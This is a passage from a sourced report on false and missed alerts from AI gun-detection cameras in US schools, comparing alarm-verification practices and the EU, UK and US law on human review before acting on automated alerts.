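Investigators heard that administrators, principals and assistant principals had received in-person training before the district switched Omnilert on, but couldn't verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. The Banner reports that there were only a few meetings on the system and no individual training. According to UA.News, the inspector general found that Smith had received no Omnilert training.

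Both accounts could be true, for example if she missed the sessions. Without a log, the district couldn't have known which principals needed to catch up.

Smith may still have had some experience with alerts. Engel says the county gets 12 false positives a day. If these were spread evenly over the 176 schools that Campus Security Today mentions, each school would get about one every two weeks. A principal could have seen dozens of alerts canceled and still not have known what to do when she didn't see a cancellation.

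### The inspector general's recommendations

The inspector general made three main recommendations in a November 2025 report. The district's safety office should review how many people receive alerts. Staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. And the district should train its executive staff and the county police on the alert procedures twice a year.

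The district said it would adopt them. It said it had already retrained all administrators and its police partners that month and reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure. It had announced the retraining about a week after the incident.

Sending alerts to fewer people is probably the most useful change, because people can't forward an alert they never received. The drawback of leaving out principals is that they may know a pupil is carrying a prop for the school play, and could lock the doors quickly if the gun were real. A district could keep principals involved by sending them only the alerts that its reviewers have validated or want help with.

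The app would have helped Smith if it showed the cancellation on the same screen as the picture, but it wouldn't have helped Douglas, who had a screenshot. Training might have helped both, but it depends on people remembering a procedure while looking at what they believe is a gun. None of the recommendations reported by the press would require a police dispatcher to ask whether the district had cancelled the alert. At Kenwood, that question would probably have been enough, because a police sergeant already knew the answer.

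Better handling of cancellations also does not stop a false alert that reviewers approve. Reviewers may have approved one at Parkville High School a few weeks after Kenwood. Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025), citing the television station WBAL, attributes the police search there to Omnilert, as did WMAR. Police temporarily moved students at around 5 p.m. and later gave the all-clear. There appears to be no public account of who passed that alert to the police, so Parkville could be a second case of an alert bypassing the reviewers, or the reviewers could have approved it by mistake.

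### Conflicting accounts of the stop

The published accounts disagree about how many students police handcuffed and searched. Early reports focused on Allen, who told The Baltimore Banner that officers handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him. Smith's letter to the school community mentioned a search of one "individual". Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, wrote that police detained Allen and other students at gunpoint and handcuffed him.

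A year later, the complaint alleged that officers forced all four students to their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their belongings. But CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that police detained all four and searched one.

The complaint's version is more likely to be right. The early accounts describe what happened to Allen without saying that police left the others alone, and WMAR-2 News reports that body-camera footage shows officers handcuffing and searching "the students". A court can check the footage. The number of students involved matters when estimating the harm of a false alert, because an armed response affects people nearby as well as the person the system flagged.

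The second CBS News report also places the cancellation after the search. This is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the district's timeline, the complaint, Omnilert's statement and the inspector general's account. If the report were right, Kenwood would be a different kind of failure, in which police acted before anyone had finished the review.

Accounts also differ on what triggered the alert. Omnilert blamed the way the Doritos bag was lit and other problems with the image. The inspector general wrote that the system had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an "unidentified item" near his hip or pocket, and had not flagged the bag. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that it looked like a gun.

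These explanations are compatible if the software assessed both the object and the hand, as Omnilert says its product does. Checking the hand should reduce false alarms, but at Kenwood it seems to have made the software more likely to flag a snack.

### The students' lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, Allen, Yui-Osa Ogbeide, Devon Thompson Jr. and Keith Winfield III sued in Baltimore County Circuit Court. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, Smith, the district's safety director and police officers. The students allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and an order that stops the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on the allegations.

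Engel says that Smith "overrides the cancellation", which implies that she knew about it. The district and the inspector general say she did not. The complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, alleges only that she didn't acknowledge the notice. The evidence made public so far favours a mistake, because investigators identified a specific way she could have missed the message. If she did know, an app and a shorter list of recipients would be the wrong remedy, and the district would need to clarify who has the authority to reverse a cancellation.

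The complaint also quotes messages that Smith and Douglas exchanged after the search. Douglas allegedly wrote that the object was a "bag of chips not a gun" and added a laughing emoji, and Smith thanked him for checking. The messages don't explain how the alert got through, but they suggest that the two saw a false alarm as harmless once it was over, which would make them more willing to forward the next one.

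The students, by contrast, report flashbacks, nightmares, anxiety and pain from the handcuffs. UA.News adds that they faced rumours at school that they had been armed. Allen was in therapy a month after the stop and avoided the benches where it happened. One officer reportedly told the boys, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." If he said this, he believed that an ordinary frightened reaction could have made the stop much more dangerous.

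Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, doubts that Smith would have called for help if the four boys had been white, and Engel thinks Smith probably wouldn't have. The inspector general found no bias, but the reported reasoning covers how the software picks out objects, not how the principal and the police decided to respond. One incident can't settle the question; someone would have to compare how staff respond to similar alerts about pupils of different races.

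Omnilert's position changed somewhat in the year after the incident. In October 2025, it told CBS News that the system had "operated as designed" and that its involvement ended when the district resolved the alert. Rogers also said the program had done what it was supposed to do. In its reply to the lawsuit, Omnilert says that what the students went through "should not have happened" and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit.

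The human reviewers worked quickly and correctly, as Omnilert says, but the text messages were also part of the system, and the inspector general thought their format could make people miss a cancellation. Engel told the television station WBAL that the lawsuit also includes a product liability claim (WBAL's report appears in WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*). The product's share of the blame may depend on who decided to send alerts by text and who chose the recipients.

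The company's marketing could also become an issue. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that the company has claimed its software can distinguish guns from harmless objects such as phones, tools and office equipment. The company could defend that claim more easily as a description of what the software is designed to do than as a promise about how often it succeeds.

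### The clarinet in Oviedo

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes' software flagged a pupil at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo. He was holding a clarinet as if it were a rifle and wearing a military-style costume for a themed dress-up day. The company's analysts reviewed the image and passed it on, the school locked down, and police went in to look for a gunman.

According to the police report, as described by The Washington Post, officers expected a man in camouflage with a rifle at his shoulder. They found no gunman, and after a closer look at the images, dispatchers told them the weapon might be a band instrument. The officers found the boy among pupils hiding in the band room. He said he hadn't realised the way he held his clarinet could set off an alert.

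The second look doesn't prove that the analysts were careless. By then, officers had searched for a gunman and found none, which made a harmless explanation much more likely. The analysts had only the pictures, and apparently nobody had told them about the dress-up day. A teacher would have known why a pupil was in camouflage and might have recognised him.

ZeroEyes denies that it made an error. A spokesperson told Ars Technica that school resource officers, security directors and superintendents consistently ask the company to forward an alert if it has any doubt about whether the threat is real. The company also said the boy deliberately held the clarinet like a rifle, which is hard to reconcile with what he told the police. In a message to parents, the principal asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

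Telling analysts to forward every doubtful image is reasonable if the next person to see it can still reject it. Omnilert's analysts do much the same in Baltimore County, but their alerts go to district staff who know the schools. ZeroEyes usually notifies the police and the school at the same time, so an analyst who forwards a doubtful image to be safe is in effect deciding to send armed officers.

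The instruction also removes much of the benefit of having a reviewer. In the earlier hypothetical school, a reviewer who dismissed only the obviously harmless half of the 100 false alerts would let 50 through, compared with five in the original example. The system is still nominally fail-closed, because a person must approve every alert, but that person has agreed to approve alerts when in doubt.

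ZeroEyes' customers may well want this. A superintendent will face far harder questions if a gunman kills a pupil after an analyst dismissed the picture than if a school locks down over a clarinet. But the people harmed by a false alarm are mostly pupils, and the company described the wishes of officials, not pupils.

### The gun that the Antioch cameras missed

On 22 January 2025, Solomon Henderson, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School, opened fire in the cafeteria. He killed Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, and then himself. Two other students were injured. The district had approved a $1 million contract in 2023 to add gun-detection software to its cameras, according to NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*.

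Omnilert told CBS News that the gun was "not visible to the camera" and that no system relying on video could have detected it. A district spokesman gave a different reason, according to the complaint in a later lawsuit. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* quotes him as saying that the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read".

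The two explanations call for different remedies. No threshold setting or software update would have helped if the gun was out of view, but a better camera position or a sharper picture might have helped if it was visible and too far away. Distance was also a problem in EUSD's 2022 exercise. The explanations could both be partly right if the gun was hidden from the nearest camera and only a few pixels long on another.

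Even prompt detection might not have prevented the injuries. Antonyous Henin, one of the wounded students, told NewsChannel 5 that the first shot hit him (*Antioch High shooting survivor sues AI gun detection companies*). An alert could have protected him only if the camera had detected the gun before Henderson fired, and there is no public account of how long the gun was out before then. The shooting lasted 17 seconds, so police from outside the school would probably have arrived too late.

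Henin sued Omnilert and System Integrations, the company that allegedly installed the system, in Davidson County Circuit Court on 1 May 2026. His claims against Omnilert are product liability, negligent misrepresentation and violations of Tennessee's consumer protection law. He accuses System Integrations of negligence in installing, configuring, testing and maintaining the system. He wants compensation, including triple damages from Omnilert under the consumer protection law. Neither company had responded to NewsChannel 5 when the station reported on the case.

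The case depends partly on what Omnilert told customers before the shooting. According to the complaint, the company advertised that it could detect guns "before a shot is fired". Henin's lawyers allege that Omnilert knew, or should have known, that detection could fail because of camera placement, distance, angle, lighting or how much of the weapon was visible. They also allege that after the shooting Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" and "saves lives" from its website and disclosed for the first time that the system could produce false alerts.

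The lawyers argue that these edits confirm Omnilert knew about the limits when it sold the system. That is possible, but a company may also edit its website because of something it has just learned. Test results or internal messages from before the 2023 contract would be much better evidence. Also, a warning about false alerts doesn't cover the failure in Nashville, which was a missed detection.

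Concealed guns are an old and obvious problem for cameras, and one of Henin's lawyers asks why the software was any better than a metal detector. The district seems to have had similar doubts. Within days it installed Evolv's walk-through scanners at Antioch as a pilot, and it later approved weapons detection for all its high schools.

### Which changes would have helped

The table compares some possible changes, including two checks that were already in place at some of the schools.

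| Change | Kenwood | Oviedo | Antioch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor's analyst reviews each alert | Already in place; the analyst forwarded it | Already in place; the analysts forwarded it | No alert to review |
| Local staff review it before anyone calls the police | Already in place; the principal went around it | Might have stopped the alert | No alert to review |
| Fewer people receive unverified alerts | Would probably have prevented the stop | Little effect | No effect |
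| A lower alert threshold | No benefit | No benefit | Might have helped if the gun was in view |
| Scanners at the entrance | No benefit | No benefit | Might have found the gun |

No change in the table would have helped at all three schools, and some conflict with each other. A lower threshold might have made an alert possible at Antioch, but it would also send reviewers more false detections like the crisp packet at Kenwood and the clarinet in Oviedo. After a shooting like the one in Nashville, a district has good reason to ask its vendor for more alerts. It then needs stricter review, whereas the analysts in Oviedo were apparently told to be less strict.

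The assigned reviewers left no alert unanswered in any of the three incidents. The closest case was Smith's attempt to reach the safety staff at Kenwood. After the incident, the district told administrators with concerns to contact its executive director of school safety or its executive director of schools directly. Its published instructions don't include a step for a principal to take if neither director answers.

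## What burglar and fire alarms show about checking before responding

American police have answered false burglar alarms for decades, and some cities have changed how they handle alarms that nobody has confirmed. These cities counted police responses before and after the change, and the counts are probably the best evidence on changing an alarm's default.

Between 94 and 99 per cent of the burglar alarms police respond to are false, according to *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020). *False Burglar Alarms, 2nd Edition* (Sampson, 2007), a guide for police, estimates that false alarms make up 10 to 25 per cent of all calls to police in the United States.

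Burglar alarms are traditionally fail-open. When a sensor trips, a monitoring centre phones the building. If nobody answers, or the person who answers can't give the right code, the centre calls the police. The police therefore go to an empty building whether a burglar or a cat set off the sensor.

### A second phone call or a witness

Enhanced call verification keeps this default but adds another chance to cancel. The monitoring centre must call at least two different numbers, usually the building and then the owner's mobile phone, and still requests the police if it reaches nobody. FARA's *Enhanced Call Verification* (2024), a leaflet from an association that works to reduce false alarms, says this cuts police responses to false alarms by 30 to 50 per cent. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, the remedies chapter of Sampson's guide,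 puts the reduction at 25 to 40 per cent.

Some of the evidence for the higher range comes from the alarm industry's own studies, according to SDM's *ECV Promoted to Reduce Police Dispatches*. Security Sales & Integration's *Seattle ECV Policy Cuts False Alarm Dispatches by 26%* reports that Seattle's false dispatches fell by 26 per cent in a year. But the city had also begun to require licences for monitoring companies and alarm users, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the extra call.

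A weakness of the second call is that an owner who is out of town may know the cleaners are due but can't see whether somebody is climbing through a window.

Verified response reverses the default, so police attend only after a witness, a guard, or audio or video from the building confirms a break-in or an attempt. Without confirmation, they don't go, which makes the system fail-closed.

Some kinds of confirmation still leave most calls to the police false. When monitoring staff listened to live sound from the building before calling, 80 per cent of the resulting calls in London and 96 per cent in Fremont, California, were false, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Cities with verified response generally exempt panic, robbery and duress alarms from confirmation because a person sets them off by hand.

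### Salt Lake City after December 2000

Salt Lake City adopted verified response on 1 December 2000. Police responses to alarms fell from 9,439 that year to 898 in 2001, according to the Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response*, and to 350 by 2016. Most of the remaining responses were to false panic, robbery and duress alarms.

The rule almost certainly caused most of this drop, because police had stopped going to unconfirmed alarms. The city also replaced its four free responses a year with fines that started at $50 for the first false alarm, and Blackstone and colleagues found that new alarm permits fell by 62 per cent. Both changes probably helped, but neither could easily explain a 90 per cent drop in one year.

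Police also recorded fewer valid alarms, down from 64 in 2000 to five in 2001. Guards may have reported the other break-ins as burglaries in progress, which police might count separately, or nobody may have caught them in time. These figures can't show how many real burglaries police missed under the new rule.

The evidence on response times is much weaker, and the sources disagree. The police department claims in its summary that officers reached high-priority emergencies nearly one minute sooner. Its award submission, in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Excellence in Problem-Oriented Policing* (2001), reports a fall from five minutes to three. Blackstone and colleagues obtained figures in which the average time from dispatch to arrival fell from 12 minutes 4 seconds in 2000 to 11 minutes 12 seconds in 2001 and 5 minutes 32 seconds in 2002.

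Response times barely changed in the year alarm responses fell by 90 per cent, then halved the year after. Blackstone and colleagues suggest that the department needed time to adapt its planning. But the police estimated that the rule freed 8,482 officer hours in its first year, which is less than an hour a week for each of the city's 198 patrol officers. That hardly seems enough to halve response times. Road improvements may have helped, and a change in how police classified or timed calls could also produce such a sudden drop.

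### Did burglars take advantage?

Opponents of verified response expected it to increase burglaries. Salt Lake City had 2,169 burglaries in 2000, 2,209 in 2001 and 2,512 in 2002, but 1,727 in 2016. The largest fall in these years, from 2,831 to 2,244, came in 1999, before the rule. A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore support either side, depending on the years chosen.

Blackstone and colleagues tried to separate the rule's effect from other trends by building a "synthetic" Salt Lake City from nine cities without verified response, weighted so that together they resembled the real city before the change. They compared the two after the change and estimated that verified response reduced alarm responses by 87 per cent and burglaries by 26 per cent, or 560 a year.

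Most of the estimated 26 per cent effect on burglaries comes from a prediction that they would have risen by about a fifth without the rule. Actual burglaries averaged about 2,070 a year from 2001 to 2016, only 4 per cent below the 2000 figure. Three cities (Evansville, Stockton and Orlando) account for 92 per cent of the prediction, so a surge in burglaries in one of them could be mistaken for an effect of Salt Lake City's alarm rule.

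The study had only three years of alarm data from before the change, and the synthetic city didn't match the real one closely in those years. Blackstone and colleagues write that they "do not claim causation". Their results give some reassurance that verified response didn't cause a large rise in burglaries, but are poor evidence that it prevented hundreds a year.

An opponent writing in SecurityInfoWatch's *Column* pointed out that property crimes in the city rose from 15,530 in 2000 to 15,859 in 2005, while the national figure fell. This comparison is even weaker, because property crime includes shoplifting and car theft, which have little to do with burglar alarms.

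### Dallas and the cities where little changed

Blackstone and colleagues also collected figures from seven other places that adopted verified response. The table compares false alarms in the year before the rule with those in the second year after it, except in Dallas, where figures are available only for the first year after.

| City | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 16,343 | 530 | −97% |
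| Salt Lake City, Utah | 9,439 | 803 | −92% |
| Burien, Washington | 1,041 | 119 | −89% |
| Dallas, Texas | 57,307 | 31,358 | −45% |
| Breckenridge, Colorado | 738 | 562 | −24% |
| Lakewood, Colorado | 7,111 | 5,979 | −16% |
| Aurora, Colorado | 14,311 | 13,180 | −8% |
| Broomfield, Colorado | 2,508 | 2,334 | −7% |

The four Colorado cities had verified response policies but still answered most false alarms. A senior police official in Broomfield said the city rarely fined anyone and let officers choose to answer alarms at quiet times. A fail-closed rule does little if the people it applies to can ignore it, as the principal's message at Kenwood also showed.

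Dallas applied its verified response rule only to businesses, from early 2006. Business burglaries fell by 0.6 per cent in a year, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Dallas Repeals Verified Response Policy* (2007), and the police chief knew of no increase in crime caused by the rule. But without a comparison with similar cities, such a small change can't rule out a small effect in either direction.

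The city council repealed the policy by 11 votes to 4 in September 2007, against the chief's advice. More than 97 per cent of the alarms were false, but one council member said he was worried about "the 2.7 percent that's left". Restaurant owners and other business people described repeated break-ins and said they had gone out at night to check their own alarms.

On 1 October 2024, Seattle began requiring supporting evidence before police respond to alarm calls. Fewer than 4 per cent of the city's 13,000 alarm calls in 2023 had involved a confirmed crime that led to an arrest or a report, according to a police letter published by KIRO 7. Seattle Police Department's *2025 SPD Year in Review* (2026) reports that crime in the city fell by 18 per cent in 2025. That figure covers all crime, including homicide, and there appears to be no public study of the alarm rule's effect on it.

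A city can also cut false alarms without changing the default. Montgomery County, Maryland, used registration, stricter checks by alarm companies and fines to reduce police responses to false alarms by 60 per cent, according to the Office of Justice Programs. That reduction was smaller than Salt Lake City's but larger than what Dallas achieved with verified response.

### The alarm industry's objections

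Alarm companies have fought verified response in many cities. They have a financial reason to do so, since a free police response makes an alarm easier to sell, but their arguments are still worth answering.

In Utah, the alarm industry's newspaper advertisements warned that "burglary is not just a property crime" and that murder, rape and assault often accompany it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Utah Police Say Alarm Association’s Efforts to Halt New False Alarm Law*. Even if most alarms are false, that alone doesn't justify ignoring them if a few involve someone in serious danger. The exemption for panic alarms partly answers this objection, but only if the victim can reach the button.

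Another objection is that somebody still has to check. *Dallas Rescinds VR* (McFadden, 2007) reports a claim by the president of the North Texas Alarm Association that 90 per cent of Dallas business owners went to their own alarms instead of hiring guards. Stan Martin, who represented the industry in a dispute over a similar Georgia rule, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that owners checking their own alarms was "a terrible risk" because they might meet the burglar. He gave no count of owners who had been hurt, but the concern is reasonable, and more serious when the alert is about a gun.

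### The positive alarm sequence

*Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification* (Rietz, 2017) explains that under NFPA 72, the American national fire alarm code, a building's fire alarms must by default sound within ten seconds of a detector's signal. With approval from the responsible official, a building can instead use a positive alarm sequence, which gives trained staff a short time to investigate before everyone hears the alarm.

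| Time allowed | What staff must do | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | Acknowledge the signal at the control panel | The general alarm sounds |
| A further 180 seconds at most | Find the source, and reset the system if it is harmless | The general alarm sounds |

A signal from a second detector normally ends the wait at once, as does pulling a manual fire alarm. The sequence therefore allows time to check but still fails open. If the office is empty, the alarm sounds after 15 seconds. If somebody acknowledges the signal but gets lost looking for the smoke, it sounds after no more than 195 seconds. Without the 15-second step, the alarm would take three minutes to sound when the office is empty.

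The code also permits "presignal" systems, in which the first signal goes to a staffed room and someone there must sound the general alarm. These can be fail-closed, since the general alarm may not sound if that person doesn't act. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Alarms & Detection* (2012) warns that presignal systems may be undesirable because they need human intervention, and Rietz says their use is extremely limited.

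Monitoring centres also favour sounding the alarm when they phone a building about a fire signal. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fire & Life Safety*, anyone on site can confirm a fire, but only an authorised person with a PIN can stop the call to the fire department. If the operator can't tell whether there is a fire, they must report it anyway, and the whole process must take no more than 90 seconds.

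Failing open is tolerable for fire alarms because a fire can grow quickly while staff investigate, whereas a needless evacuation usually interrupts lessons for a few minutes. Pupils practise the route, and firefighters responding to a false alarm don't point guns at anyone. Under the earlier rule for weighing delay against a false intervention, holding a real alert does far more harm than acting on a false one.

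Other protections can make waiting safer. The Minnesota State Fire Marshal's *Delayed and staged evacuations for schools* allows the sequence only in schools with full sprinklers or extensive smoke detection. It allows another 60 seconds for investigation if the building has sprinklers throughout and is made of materials that don't burn. There appears to be no before-and-after count of fires or evacuations under the sequence, so the design is well developed, but the delay has not been proven safe by measurement.

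Evacuation is no longer a safe default when there may be a gunman. When a fire alarm sounded during the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, pupils who had trained to leave for a fire and lock down for a shooting didn't know which to do, according to The Daily Herald's *Conundrum of a fire alarm with gunfire*. Campus Safety's *Fact Check* calls the claim that the gunman pulled the alarm a myth, but the alarm would have confused pupils whoever set it off. The Indiana State Fire Marshal's *Guidance to Schools for Unplanned Fire Alarms* now lets schools with a positive alarm sequence stay put for up to three minutes while they investigate. They must then evacuate unless somebody has verified an active shooter on the property.

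### How far this carries over to guns

Waiting for a guard probably did not delay the response to burglar alarms in Salt Lake City. Police had taken 40 minutes on average to answer one, while private guards typically arrive in six to 15 minutes. Police treat a reported gun at a school far more urgently, and at Kenwood the first officer arrived two minutes after dispatch. Waiting ten minutes for a guard would be a serious delay there, but checking the picture takes only seconds.

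A guard can also check a burglar alarm by looking for a broken window. But someone with a gun may have moved to another corridor before anyone arrives, so verified response is a better precedent for checking through cameras than for sending staff to look.

However, a false gun alert can end in an armed stop like the one at Kenwood, while a false burglar alarm often sends officers to an empty building. Cities adopted verified response mainly to save police time, so a school has a much stronger reason to check first.

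Police still answer panic alarms immediately, even though 99 per cent of those in Salt Lake City are false. Supporters of a fail-open gun detector could argue that gun alerts deserve the same response, because they too may mean that somebody is about to die. But a gun alert starts with software, like a signal from a motion sensor, rather than with a person's decision to press a button. It also comes with a picture that somebody can examine, whereas police may have no quick way to check why somebody pressed a panic button.

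The 15-second acknowledgement is the easiest part of the fire alarm sequence to copy, because it shows almost at once when no reviewer is at the desk, whatever the system does next. The automatic general alarm is harder to copy. The closest equivalent to an evacuation is a lockdown, which also protects people without sending anyone armed towards the pupil on camera. But a lockdown frightens people more and can trap them in a room with the attacker. The fire alarm sequence has no equivalent to armed dispatch, because a mistaken evacuation doesn't send anyone to confront a suspect.

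Even a second detector is less useful for guns than for fires. Smoke that reaches another detector is good evidence that a fire is spreading, but two cameras can both misidentify a clarinet as a gun when a boy carries it past them.

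## What the law requires before an alert is acted on

Laws on AI alerts are seldom as specific as the American fire code, which sets how many seconds a building's staff have before the alarm sounds. The clearest fail-closed rule is in the European Union's AI Act, which forbids acting on certain face matches until two people have confirmed them. That rule doesn't cover gun detection and won't apply until December 2027. In the United States, the Constitution limits what officers may do to a person after an alert, but the school and its vendor mostly decide whether an unreviewed alert reaches those officers.

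### Two people for a face match

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which have the strictest duties of any systems the Act allows. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and halt it "in a safe state". These duties give somebody the power to block an alert but don't require anyone to confirm each one. A fail-open system could probably comply if a trained person had a real chance to override it. Article 14 doesn't define "a safe state", and people disagree about what that means for a gun alarm.

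The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The operator may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If either doesn't answer, the operator may not act. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the significant consequences of an incorrect match as the reason for the rule.

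The word "separately" suggests that each person should form their own judgement, which fits the experiments in which a first verdict swayed the second reviewer. But Article 14 doesn't explicitly require hiding the first verdict. A guard who taps "confirm" after seeing a colleague's tick might satisfy the wording and add very little protection.

The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers a second check disproportionate. There is a practical case for this, since a lone officer may lose a wanted person while waiting for a colleague. But a police officer may then be able to stop someone without a second check, even though a shop guard may need one before asking the same person to leave.

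### Which alerts fall outside the rule

The two-person rule applies only to the first of three kinds of biometric system the Act lists as high-risk. The extract in Statewatch's *Annex I* lists emotion recognition as a separate entry. The table applies that list to different alerts, using examples from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) and its *Biometrics* page for companies.

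| Alert | Category | Must two people confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Face match from a ceiling camera, private operator | Remote identification | Yes |
| Face match from a ceiling camera, police operator | Remote identification | Yes, unless EU or national law exempts the police |
| Banned fan's face at a stadium gate | Not remote, because fans step up to the camera | No |
| "Aggressive posture" | Emotion recognition | No |
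| Gun or suspicious object | Object search without biometric data | No |

A gun detector in a European school could therefore send police on an unreviewed alert without breaking the two-person rule. It might be high-risk under another heading of the Act, but then only the general oversight duties would apply. If the software then tracked the suspect by matching his face against a database, two people would have to confirm the match.

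The stadium example is harder to defend. A false match at the gate can humiliate a fan as much as one from a ceiling camera, and stepping up to a camera doesn't make the match more reliable. A shop system that scans everyone who walks in would probably still count as remote, because the European Commission says that telling people about a system doesn't make them active participants. But a retailer could try to argue that its entrance works like a stadium gate.

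The duties for behaviour analysis can depend on what the supplier claims the software detects. Software that infers anger from posture and movement counts as emotion recognition, but software that only observes that somebody is smiling does not. A supplier that relabelled an "aggression" alert as "raised arms" might escape the high-risk category without changing how the software works. In schools and workplaces, the Act bans emotion recognition except for medical or safety reasons, and a school would presumably argue that its aggression detector is for safety. Software that infers a mood from typed text, as some student monitoring does, isn't biometric under the draft.

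These readings could change. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, though the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says national authorities are expected to follow them. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy.

### When European police may use live identification

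Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists them as searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The ban does not cover a shop that looks for thieves on its own behalf.

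An exception is available only if the country has passed a law that allows it. A judge or an independent authority must also approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start using the cameras first and ask for approval within 24 hours, so the law fails open for up to a day.

The law does not fail open for an arrest, because even with approval, police may not take a decision that harms somebody's legal position solely on the system's output. The Future of Privacy Forum links this rule to the two-person check, but a country can exempt its police from that check. One officer who properly compares the faces and looks for other evidence might then be enough.

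### The postponed dates

The ban in Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but Article 14 has not yet taken effect. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as the reasons.

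Many older systems may never have to comply. The high-risk rules cover a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Under the AI Act, a retailer that installs facial recognition in 2027 could therefore keep using it with one reviewer or none.

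### What counts as meaningful human involvement

European data protection law restricts acting on some alerts without human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, but people usually still have the right to ask a person to reconsider the decision. Reconsideration can come too late if guards have already thrown someone out of a shop.

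If an unanswered alert automatically bars a shopper at the door, no person has made the decision, and Article 22 could well apply. If the alert only sends a guard, who then chooses what to do, the legal question is whether the guard really made the decision or just followed the alert.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A token review doesn't count. It is doubtful that Rite Aid's employees would have met this test, because although they could reject a match, the company hadn't taught them how to compare faces.

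The Court of Justice tightened the rule in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same argument could apply to a company that supplies face matches if shops almost always act on its alerts. But being asked to leave a shop may be less serious than being refused a loan, so a court might not find the effect significant enough for the rule to apply.

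A separate EU directive, not the GDPR, applies to police investigating crime. It requires countries to ban purely automated decisions that seriously harm people unless a law allows them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

Police in England and Wales use live facial recognition under general policing, human rights, equality and data protection law rather than a dedicated Act. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because the force's policy left officers too much discretion over who to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. In April 2026, the High Court upheld a Metropolitan Police policy that was more detailed on those points.

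Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, leaves the decision to approach someone to an officer. This makes the alert fail-closed in principle, but one person makes the decision instead of two. The officer still needs a legal power to search or arrest the person, which normally requires reasonable grounds for suspicion.

For private operators such as shops, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act loosened the general limits on automated decisions but kept tighter ones for sensitive data, including face data used to identify people.

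The Home Office opened a consultation in December 2025 on a dedicated legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. A new law could settle whether a brief check by one officer is enough before police act on an alert.

### When an alert justifies a stop in the United States

An American police officer doesn't need suspicion to drive to a school and look around. The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures, applies once the officer stops somebody. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a brief stop requires reasonable suspicion based on specific facts, and a pat-down requires reason to think the person is armed and dangerous. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard. A school's system can therefore lawfully send officers in response to an unverified alert, even if the alert wouldn't entitle them to search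 anyone.

The Supreme Court case closest to an unverified gun alert is *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found a gun, but the Court unanimously held the search unlawful. The caller's description helped police pick out the right person but gave them no reason to believe he was armed. The Court also refused to lower the standard just because the tip was about a gun.

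A camera alert is better than that tip in one respect, because it comes with a picture. If the picture clearly shows a rifle, an officer who has looked at it probably has reasonable suspicion. If nobody has looked, the officer has only the software's track record to rely on. Courts haven't set a percentage for reasonable suspicion, but a record like Baltimore County's would be poor support for a stop.

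Schools may get more leeway. In *J.L.*, the Court left open whether officers could act on weaker information in places such as schools and airports, where people expect less privacy. Under *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), school staff can search a pupil without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds, and many courts apply that standard to school resource officers too. But an alert that reviewers have cancelled doesn't provide reasonable grounds.

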